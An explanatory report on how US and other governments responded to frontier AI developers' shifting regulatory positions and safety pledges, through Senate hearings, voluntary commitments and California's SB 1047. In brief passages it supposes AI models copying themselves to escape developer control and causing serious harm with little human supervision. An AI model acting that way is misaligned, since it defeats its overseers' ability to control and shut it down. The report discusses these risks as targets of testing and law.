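# How governments respond when frontier AI companies change their positions on regulation and safety

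## Statements, commitments and the law that applies to each

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have advised governments on AI rules and published promises about how they will test and guard their own models. Some of the advice and some of the promises have since changed. *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (Tech Brew, 2025) describes one such change. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended that the United States create an agency to license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that pre-approval, which requires a government body to clear a model before its release, would be "disastrous". Governments have responded to such changes with hearings, new statutes, investigations and lawsuits. Which of these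 they can use depends largely on what the company said, to whom, and in what form.

### Three kinds of change

The law distinguishes between changing an opinion, changing a promise and failing to keep a promise, though critics often call all of these broken promises. An invented developer called Harrow can illustrate the three cases.

A *changed policy position* is a new opinion about what the law should be. Harrow's chief executive tells a legislature that it should require licenses for large models. Two years later she testifies against a licensing bill, arguing that the agency would be slow and foreign rivals would gain. Legislators may trust her less. But she made no promise and misstated no facts, and no general rule of American law requires a company to keep the same view of legislation.

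A *revised commitment* is a promise that the company openly replaces with another. Harrow publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the first version, Harrow promises that outside experts will test every new model before release to see whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. A year later, Harrow publishes a second version, in which it promises outside tests only when a model is clearly more capable than the last one. It then releases a minor update without an outside test. The release complies with the framework in force on that day, although people who valued the first version have lost the outside test it promised.

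An *unkept commitment* is a promise that a company breaks without first withdrawing it. Suppose Harrow leaves the first version on its website, skips the outside test because a launch date is near, and tells nobody. The document now misleads readers about what Harrow does, which makes a legal claim much easier to establish.

Real cases are often harder to classify. If Harrow rewrites its framework the night before a launch, it has formally revised a commitment, but a customer who signed up relying on the older text will feel that Harrow broke its word. A company may also deny that its text ever required the step it skipped, and vague wording makes that easier.

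### Where companies make statements, and who can act on them

Executives make some of their statements in testimony to Congress. Congress can question witnesses, demand documents and write laws, but it cannot prosecute anyone. Federal prosecutors in the Department of Justice do that, mainly under two statutes. The perjury statute makes it a crime to knowingly state a material falsehood under oath, meaning one important enough to affect the decision of the person or body that receives it. An honest mistake is not perjury, because the statute applies to a person who affirms a material matter "which he does not believe to be true", as reproduced on the UMKC law school page *18 U.S.C. §1621. Perjury generally*. The false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, does not require an oath. Either offence ordinarily carries up to five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False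 Statements and Perjury* (2018).

Whether a witness takes an oath depends on the committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the 2023 hearing, shows that the chair swore in the witnesses and called this his committee's custom. In Cristiano Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the 2025 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, no oath precedes the opening statements. Without an oath, a prosecutor has to rely on the false-statement law, which covers only some statements to Congress. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, it applies to the legislative branch only in administrative matters, such as payment claims and documents that a law requires people to file, or in an "investigation or review" under a committee's authority. Congress set this limit so that ordinary people could write to their representatives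 without fear of prosecution. It leaves room for argument about whether the law covers a hearing at which senators simply ask executives for their views on policy.

Most pledges to governments are voluntary public promises that no statute requires and that carry no penalty of their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and tracks company policies, describes one such pledge in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Seoul pledge gave no regulator the power to fine them for that,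 though a government could criticise them or pass a law.

Lying to a federal agency can be a crime. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to treat the false-statement law as covering every statement in executive-branch matters, whether oral or written, sworn or unsworn. A company could face prosecution if it knowingly gave an agency false results from tests it had already run, in a matter within the agency's jurisdiction, but not solely because it was late with tests it had promised.

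A safety framework on a company's website has no single addressee. Customers, journalists, investors and officials can all read it, and several enforcers may take an interest. At the federal level the main one is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which acts against deceptive practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out what it looks for:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
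- a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances;
- a point that is material, in the sense that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

The FTC need not show that the statement actually misled anyone or was intended to deceive. Its case is therefore easier to prove than a prosecutor's, but the penalties are lighter and do not include prison. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws in their own states and can sue without federal permission.

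Companies also write documents for customers and investors, such as terms of service, sales contracts and the papers that accompany a sale of shares. People who relied on these documents can sue the company themselves, customers for breach of contract and investors over false statements that mattered to their decision to invest. In these disputes, as in contested government cases, a court decides what the words meant and whether they were false.

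### Fact and promise

Unlike a promise about the future, a statement about the past or present is true or false when the speaker makes it. For instance, Altman testified at the 2023 hearing that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and an investigator with access to the company's records could check that claim. The table applies this distinction to four statements that the fictional Harrow might make.

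| Harrow's statement | Kind | When the law can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts tested this model for six weeks." | Fact | When it is false and material; prosecutors must also prove that the speaker knew |
| "Outside experts will test all our models." | Promise | When a contract, statute or order makes it binding, or when Harrow never meant to keep it |
| "Congress should license large models." | Opinion | Rarely, and then only if the speaker did not hold the opinion or it conveyed a false fact |
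| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Puffery | Rarely, because it is too vague for anyone to rely on |

Small changes in wording can move a sentence from one row to another. "We will test our models" is a promise, while "we test our models" is a claim about current practice that becomes false once the company stops testing.

A promise can become binding in a few ways. Harrow might write its testing pledge into a contract with a hospital, which could then sue if Harrow skipped the tests. It might settle a case with the FTC and accept an order. If it then breached the order, it could face civil penalties, which are sums a court orders a company to pay the government without a criminal conviction. Or a legislature might attach duties to the safety framework itself, as California did in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*,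 a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes.

Even without a contract, statute or order, a broken promise can be fraud if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it. The California Supreme Court reasoned in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) that a promise implies an intention to perform, so a promise made without that intention misstates a fact, the speaker's state of mind. Lawyers call this promissory fraud, and it is hard to prove. Madnick (2026), in *The promise is the lie*, advises litigators that a claim depends on facts showing that the promisor had no intention of performing when the promise was made.

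A California appeal court applied the rule in 2016, in a case against Clear Skies Nevada. The plaintiffs could show only that someone had told them a credit sequence would be fixed and that nobody fixed it. The court found no evidence of fraudulent intent as opposed to negligence.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer that hired evaluators, ran its promised tests for two years and then stopped would have a strong defence, because its early conduct suggests that it meant what it said. The company itself holds the evidence that could defeat this defence, such as a message from the week of the announcement saying that nobody planned to run the tests. *California Jury Instruction CACI 1902 False Promise* cites authorities that require a plaintiff to allege each element of fraud with particularity, including justifiable reliance and resulting damage. An outsider must therefore supply specifics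 before seeing the company's files, whereas public enforcers can demand documents during an investigation.

Consumer protection law somewhat blurs the line between fact and promise. The FTC lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has treated as deceptive, so breaking a promise closely tied to a product can count as deceptive even without proof that the company never meant to keep it. Whether promises in a safety framework are tied closely enough to a product is open to dispute. An enforcer would point out that the FTC presumes express claims and safety claims to be material. The company would answer that few people choose a chatbot after reading its developer's framework, and that much of the document concerns weapons and large-scale attacks, not dangers to the customer. It might add that the framework warns readers that it may change. That warning might not be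 enough, because the FTC judges the overall impression a company's statements leave and does not accept that fine print always corrects a misleading headline.

Vague praise is safer for the company but does not always protect it. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it rejected that defence from a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced other exaggerated claims around it. The FTC might treat "Safety comes first" similarly if it appeared alongside a false account of testing.

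### What a safety framework contains, and why a company may revise it

Safety frameworks differ in length and strictness, but most have a similar structure. The developer names the dangers it worries about, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the level of capability at which a model would become dangerous. It commits to tests that try to draw out everything the model can do, since a careless test can make a capable model look harmless. If a model reaches the dangerous level, the framework calls for stronger measures, such as tighter security around the model or limits on its release. METR found in 2024 that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with detailed policies before the Seoul summit, provided for testing during training, before deployment and after it, and included plans to explore oversight by boards or third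 parties.

The frameworks are designed to be revised. In its December 2025 edition of the same document, METR lists "Updating Policies Over Time", with a procedure for making the changes, as one of the elements they share. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, and four of them date from February to May 2026.

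Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a commitment. A test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in 2023 may no longer be useful once every new model passes it. Researchers may discover that a test measured the wrong skill, or a danger may appear that the original commitment didn't cover. Singer and colleagues say governments face the same difficulty, because AI changes so fast that an early rule can lock in a policy that does not work, while a late one leaves the public exposed.

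The same freedom lets a developer drop a safeguard because it is expensive or because a competitor has none. The published text may look much the same as it would for a justified change, since a company can describe almost any change as an improvement. A dated list of changes helps, as does a reason for each one that outsiders can test. Timing also matters, because a developer may withdraw a test shortly before its new model would have failed it. That is as much a formal revision of the framework as replacing a faulty test with a better one, and a regulator may need the test results and internal messages to tell the two apart.

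## 2023: executives ask for licensing and governments accept voluntary pledges

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first in a series of hearings on AI regulation. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and was obliged to do better with AI. Senators from both parties returned to that failure throughout the morning.

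### Altman's three recommendations

In his opening statement Altman said that government intervention would be critical, and that Washington might consider licensing and testing requirements for powerful models. He became more specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he proposed:

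- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away;
- a set of safety standards, including specific tests that a model has to pass before release;
- independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency check whether a model meets the standards.

Altman suggested testing, for example, whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He also suggested that auditors check a model's percentage score on particular questions against a pass mark. Together these recommendations amount to pre-approval.

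Altman (2023) put the idea less strongly in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his prepared statement for the hearing. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration" above a threshold of capabilities, with incentives for full compliance. Registration can be a much lighter duty than licensing, since a company may only have to tell the government what it is building. He also did not ask for a new agency in the statement.

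The spoken and written versions also differ on outside checks. Altman told the senators that before releasing any new system, OpenAI engages external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". In the written version, the experts give feedback. Its main example is a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was still exploring further external validation. His third recommendation would therefore have required more than the written account shows OpenAI doing at the time.

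### The limits he attached

Altman did not want a license for every AI system. He told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that a new law should not hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest way to separate them from the largest developers would be a threshold based on compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Legislators would have to adjust the threshold over time, for instance by lowering it as more efficient methods produced the same ability with less compute.

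He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. With a capability threshold, nobody knows whether the law applies until someone has tested the model, and the developer can usually test it first.

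Altman set the most important limit on his licensing proposal in an exchange with Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as the technology approached artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad, human-like ability, and he said that might take a long time. By that standard, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that spring, would not have needed a license. Earlier, however, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had asked whether "these tools you're creating" should require one, and Altman had said yes without that qualification.

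He also said that national rules would not be enough. He argued that the United States should act first and then use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to draw other countries into common standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

### How the senators replied

Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. He doubted that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise. Graham, the most enthusiastic, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Cory Booker of New Jersey and Peter Welch of Vermont as supporters of a federal AI agency.

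Others were less sure. Kennedy warned that Congress might enthusiastically regulate a technology it did not understand, and damage it. He also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said that he loved his current job and, when asked about his pay, that he had no equity in OpenAI. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had other priorities. His office put election integrity and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

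The witnesses disagreed about the agency too. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators. She told Graham that IBM did not think a new body was necessary, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Marcus wanted a safety review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, with monitoring after release. He warned the senators against relying on companies' good intentions because "missions drift", citing OpenAI's growing dependence on Microsoft.

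Booker raised the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected only a small number of providers to build the most advanced models, and saw some benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch. His answer is reasonable on safety, but it also shows why licensing can suit established companies. Altman's exemption would protect a start-up while it was small, but once it approached the frontier, it would need permission under standards that regulators had probably developed with input from its larger rivals.

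### The written answers of June

Altman answered the senators' further questions in a letter dated 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available security. He compared the arrangement to licensing in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing. He left open how a law should define the covered models and how it should avoid burdening smaller firms. He did not mention a new agency.

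Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, which was close to Altman's own second recommendation. Altman did not supply one, and instead offered a "snapshot" of a process that OpenAI was constantly refining. For some risks the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model should refuse, while for others it judged whether its understanding of the risk had settled at a point it considered safe. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while small updates went through only some of the tests.

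Altman wrote that OpenAI and other developers were still researching standardised evaluations for dangerous capabilities. This suggests that an agency created in 2023 would have had to begin by inventing the tests. The recommendation may still have been sincere, since one purpose of a public standard is to settle questions that companies have not settled themselves.

Durbin had asked about liability, another way to control companies that doesn't require licensing. Altman answered that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models and the users should each be responsible for the choices they control. He argued that very strict liability would push companies to censor their products, while very weak liability would let them profit while society bore the harm. He also wanted courts to consider whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether a user had deliberately bypassed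 them.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

Two days before the date on that letter, TIME magazine published *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). It reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. TIME had obtained its documents through freedom of information requests, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*.

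The dispute concerned the draft's "high risk" category. According to the TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), OpenAI repeatedly argued to European officials during 2022 that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as high risk. These systems included GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and the image generator DALL-E 2. The label would have brought strict legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

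There was a respectable argument for OpenAI's position. At the Senate hearing, Montgomery described the European approach as regulating a technology according to the context of its use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a legislator might sensibly put the duties on the hospital or employer that uses it for something dangerous. But Hirono's objection to Montgomery also applies here. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and a law based only on intended uses may not cover the fraud.

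OpenAI appears to have had some success. Digital Watch noted that the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 included amendments OpenAI had proposed. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights reviewed OpenAI's paper at TIME's request and concluded that the company "got what they asked for", the International Business Times reported. In her view, large technology companies were using talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. The matching text is good evidence that OpenAI got what it wanted, but weaker evidence that its paper was the cause, because many parties try to influence a law of this size.

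### Did the two positions conflict?

OpenAI lobbied in Brussels in 2022, before Altman testified in Washington in May 2023, so the lobbying could not have been a retreat from the testimony. The two positions also concerned different models. OpenAI's examples in Brussels were GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, while Altman wanted licenses for systems more powerful than any then available. A company can consistently hold that a weak model should be exempt from strict obligations and that a far stronger one should require a license.

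That defence does less to justify the breadth of the European request. According to TIME, OpenAI's argument covered its general-purpose systems as a group, with the two older models as examples. An exemption for the whole group would also have covered GPT-4 and the more capable models after it, unless legislators had added a capability threshold of the kind Altman described to Ossoff.

The duties also overlap. When Blumenthal suggested independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on AI models, Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. The high-risk label would have made transparency a legal duty. OpenAI could answer that it objected to the label and its other obligations, not to disclosure. Even so, the company sought lighter duties in the jurisdiction closest to passing a binding law, while endorsing heavy ones where licensing was still under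 discussion.

The positions therefore do not contradict each other outright, but OpenAI was more willing to accept strict rules for future models than moderate rules for its existing products. Senators who had praised Altman's openness to regulation had good reason to want to know this, though it gave them no legal claim against him because his support for licensing was an opinion.

### The White House commitments

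On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had accepted a set of eight voluntary commitments. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September. The main promises were:

- to test the security of AI systems, internally and with outsiders, before release;
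- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments, including dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
- to invest in cybersecurity and protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need in order to copy it;
- to develop and use watermarks for AI-generated audio and images;
- to publish reports on what each system can do, where it fails and which uses are appropriate.

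*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the commitments as non-binding. It lists a commitment to treat model weights as core intellectual property, which companies already have a commercial reason to do. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported. The commitments partly met Altman's second and third recommendations but did not address his first. No agency could grant or withdraw a license, and a company that skipped a promised test faced no penalty under the pledge.

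The wording also limited which models the commitments covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of the signatories' compliance, explains that the July version applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This excluded models already on the market that summer and any later model that merely matched the best existing one. The White House changed the wording for the September signatories but again limited the commitments to models more powerful than a current one.

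The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. They set no end date, so the pledges could last indefinitely if Congress did nothing. A stated intention is also hard to challenge in court, for the same reasons that promissory fraud is hard to prove.

### Why officials accepted pledges

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the pledges a critical step towards responsible AI and said that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. The Biden administration may have started with pledges because a president can obtain a promise as soon as a company is willing to give it, whereas a licensing statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress. Durbin had told the May hearing that the Senate was created to slow things down, and in July his colleagues were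 still working out what they wanted. The same Senate Judiciary Committee panel held a hearing on principles for regulation four days after the White House announcement, and one on legislation on 12 September.

The companies and some legislators had also asked for voluntary action in the meantime. Blumenthal said in May that the industry did not have to wait for Congress. Altman wrote in his prepared testimony that he had discussed AI with the president and vice president earlier that month and looked forward to announcing "meaningful steps" with the administration. In his June letter, he saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing before release, labelling the origin of content, and trust and safety before new laws took effect. The July pledges covered much of that list.

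Officials could have foreseen that pledges would make binding rules harder to justify. Once companies have promised to test their models, a legislator who wants to require the tests has to explain why the promise is not enough, which is hard to do before anyone has broken it. But a pledge also gives the public a written standard to hold companies to, and a later legislature can turn it into law with less argument about what the duties should be.

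### Measuring compliance

No regulator was responsible for checking the promises, so outsiders did it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the companies on evidence they had made public. This method works much better for some commitments than for others. For example, a promise to publish reports on a model's abilities and limits is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the company published them.

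Security is much harder to judge from outside. A developer that describes in detail how it protects its model weights may help a thief, so a careful company and a careless one can both publish very little and receive the same low score. Outsiders also can't see what a company shares privately with a government. A high score can be misleading too, because a company with a good policy department can describe procedures that its engineers skip when a launch is close.

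A score also cannot show that a pledge changed a company's behavior. OpenAI published the GPT-4 System Card, which described its dangerous-capability tests and safeguards, in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House pledge. If it kept publishing similar documents afterwards, a scorer would rightly credit it with keeping the pledge, although it might have published them anyway.

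## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the first attempt to turn pledges into law

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists all seven companies that had signed the White House pledge in July 2023. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

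Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company had chosen those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". None of the White House commitments had required a company to hold back a model.

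The companies would set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they published their reasons. A company could therefore comply by choosing a threshold so high that none of its models came near it.

Governments already had some reason to doubt such promises. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

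### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years. By the following summer OpenAI had disbanded the team, as ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* noted, and Fortune had reported that the company never fulfilled the pledge.

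Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, cited the Fortune story in a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. They also asked whether the company would let government agencies test its next major model before release, and requested documents showing how it planned to meet its White House commitments.

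According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years".

That answer is difficult to check because an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had, how much of it went to safety, and which projects the company counted. "Safety-related research" could include routine work on current products, but OpenAI's original pledge was for research on future systems. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is also much less than a fifth of everything it acquired afterwards, and the senators did not distinguish between the two in their question. Since the promise ran for several years, OpenAI could also say that a slow start did not break it.

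The senators wrote as individuals, not on behalf of a committee, so they could not compel an answer, and the false-statement law would probably not have covered a false one.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The final text applied only to the largest models and focused mainly on catastrophes (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

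A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that further trained a covered model would also be covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would set the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

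The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

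Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down fully. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to those that others had already downloaded.

The developer also had to have a written safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full text on request. It could revise the protocol, but had to publish any material change within 30 days.

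SB 1047 required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records that would allow others to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. The developer made that judgement itself, without needing an official's approval, and had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release.

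From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The bill protected employees who took safety concerns to the state, and it prohibited false or misleading statements about a protocol if those statements violated other state law.

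The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order a company to stop, even before anyone was hurt. The largest civil penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

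Courts could also award damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company that wrote a weak protocol, or ignored a strong one, would be easier to hold liable.

### How much the companies had already promised

Wiener described the bill as a way to put existing commitments into law. The comparison below shows that this was largely true of testing and publication but less true of outside supervision.

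| Duty in SB 1047 | Earlier pledge | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Minimum contents, and the full text for the attorney general |
| Test for critical harm before release | White House and Seoul: assess risks before release | Records that let others repeat the tests |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Seoul: no release if risks stay above the company's own threshold | A legal standard that a court applies |
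| Protect model weights | White House and Seoul: invest in security | Protection in place before training starts |
| Annual independent audit | Seoul: consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | A compulsory audit with a published report |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | White House: share information about risks | A deadline and a named recipient |
| Full shutdown capability | No specific pledge | A new duty |

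The right-hand column explains much of the opposition. A company could intend to keep its Seoul promise and still not want a court to decide whether its tests were good enough.

### Anthropic asks for changes

Anthropic (2024) set out its position on 23 July in a letter headed "support if amended". The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. It described the protocols the bill required as "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

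Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The July version of the bill would have let the state write guidance on safety protocols and sue companies whose protocols fell short, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months on the company's own safety framework, yet the first product launch under that framework exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that a new agency with no experience of building such models might enforce the wrong precautions.

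Anthropic proposed a system of deterrence instead. Large developers would have to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but could decide what it contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

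The weakness of deterrence is that the legal penalty for a poor protocol comes after the catastrophe. A company that expects to escape blame, or could not pay the damages, has less reason to take precautions. Anthropic's proposal allowed the state to step in earlier if a catastrophe was imminent, but an official would have to recognise the danger in time.

Anthropic's smaller requests included 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protections, and the removal of criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury".

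The legislature adopted many of the changes in August. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency that Anthropic had objected to, but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency. It also narrowed enforcement before harm occurred and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to liability. It kept the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that cloud providers identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

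On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was still concerned about the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also wrote that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he feared Congress would not act in time.

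Anthropic thought one of the bill's main benefits was that it would force companies to be honest about their safety protocols. It claimed in its letter that nothing then prevented companies from making misleading statements about them. This overlooked consumer protection laws, but it was unclear how far those laws covered safety protocols, and SB 1047 would have given the attorney general clearer grounds to act.

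### OpenAI and the other opponents

OpenAI declared its opposition on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported the bill's focus on developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate it. Kwon, who signed the letter, gave several reasons:

- chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and the experts on them work in federal agencies;
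- states that hired from the same small pool of experts would weaken the federal effort;
- a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and make it harder for the United States to shape global standards;
- engineers and companies might leave California.

The letter left some subjects to the states, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

OpenAI relied partly on members of Congress, quoting Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren said she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

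Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta argued that the bill threatened to make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, two prominent investors in technology start-ups, also campaigned against the bill. Y Combinator claimed that the perjury penalty in an earlier draft could send developers to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Wiener answered that a mistaken prediction is not perjury. The final bill required a senior officer to sign the statement of compliance, but the section on that statement did not mention perjury. The investors also feared that the bill would hurt start-ups, though a company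 that spent less than $100 million training a new model would have had no duties as its developer.

Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, broke with most of the industry in late August and said that California should probably pass the bill.

### Wiener and the former employees reply

Wiener responded to OpenAI within hours. In his press release, preserved by Longterm Wiki as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he said the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing the bill but did not argue that the testing or shutdown duties were unworkable.

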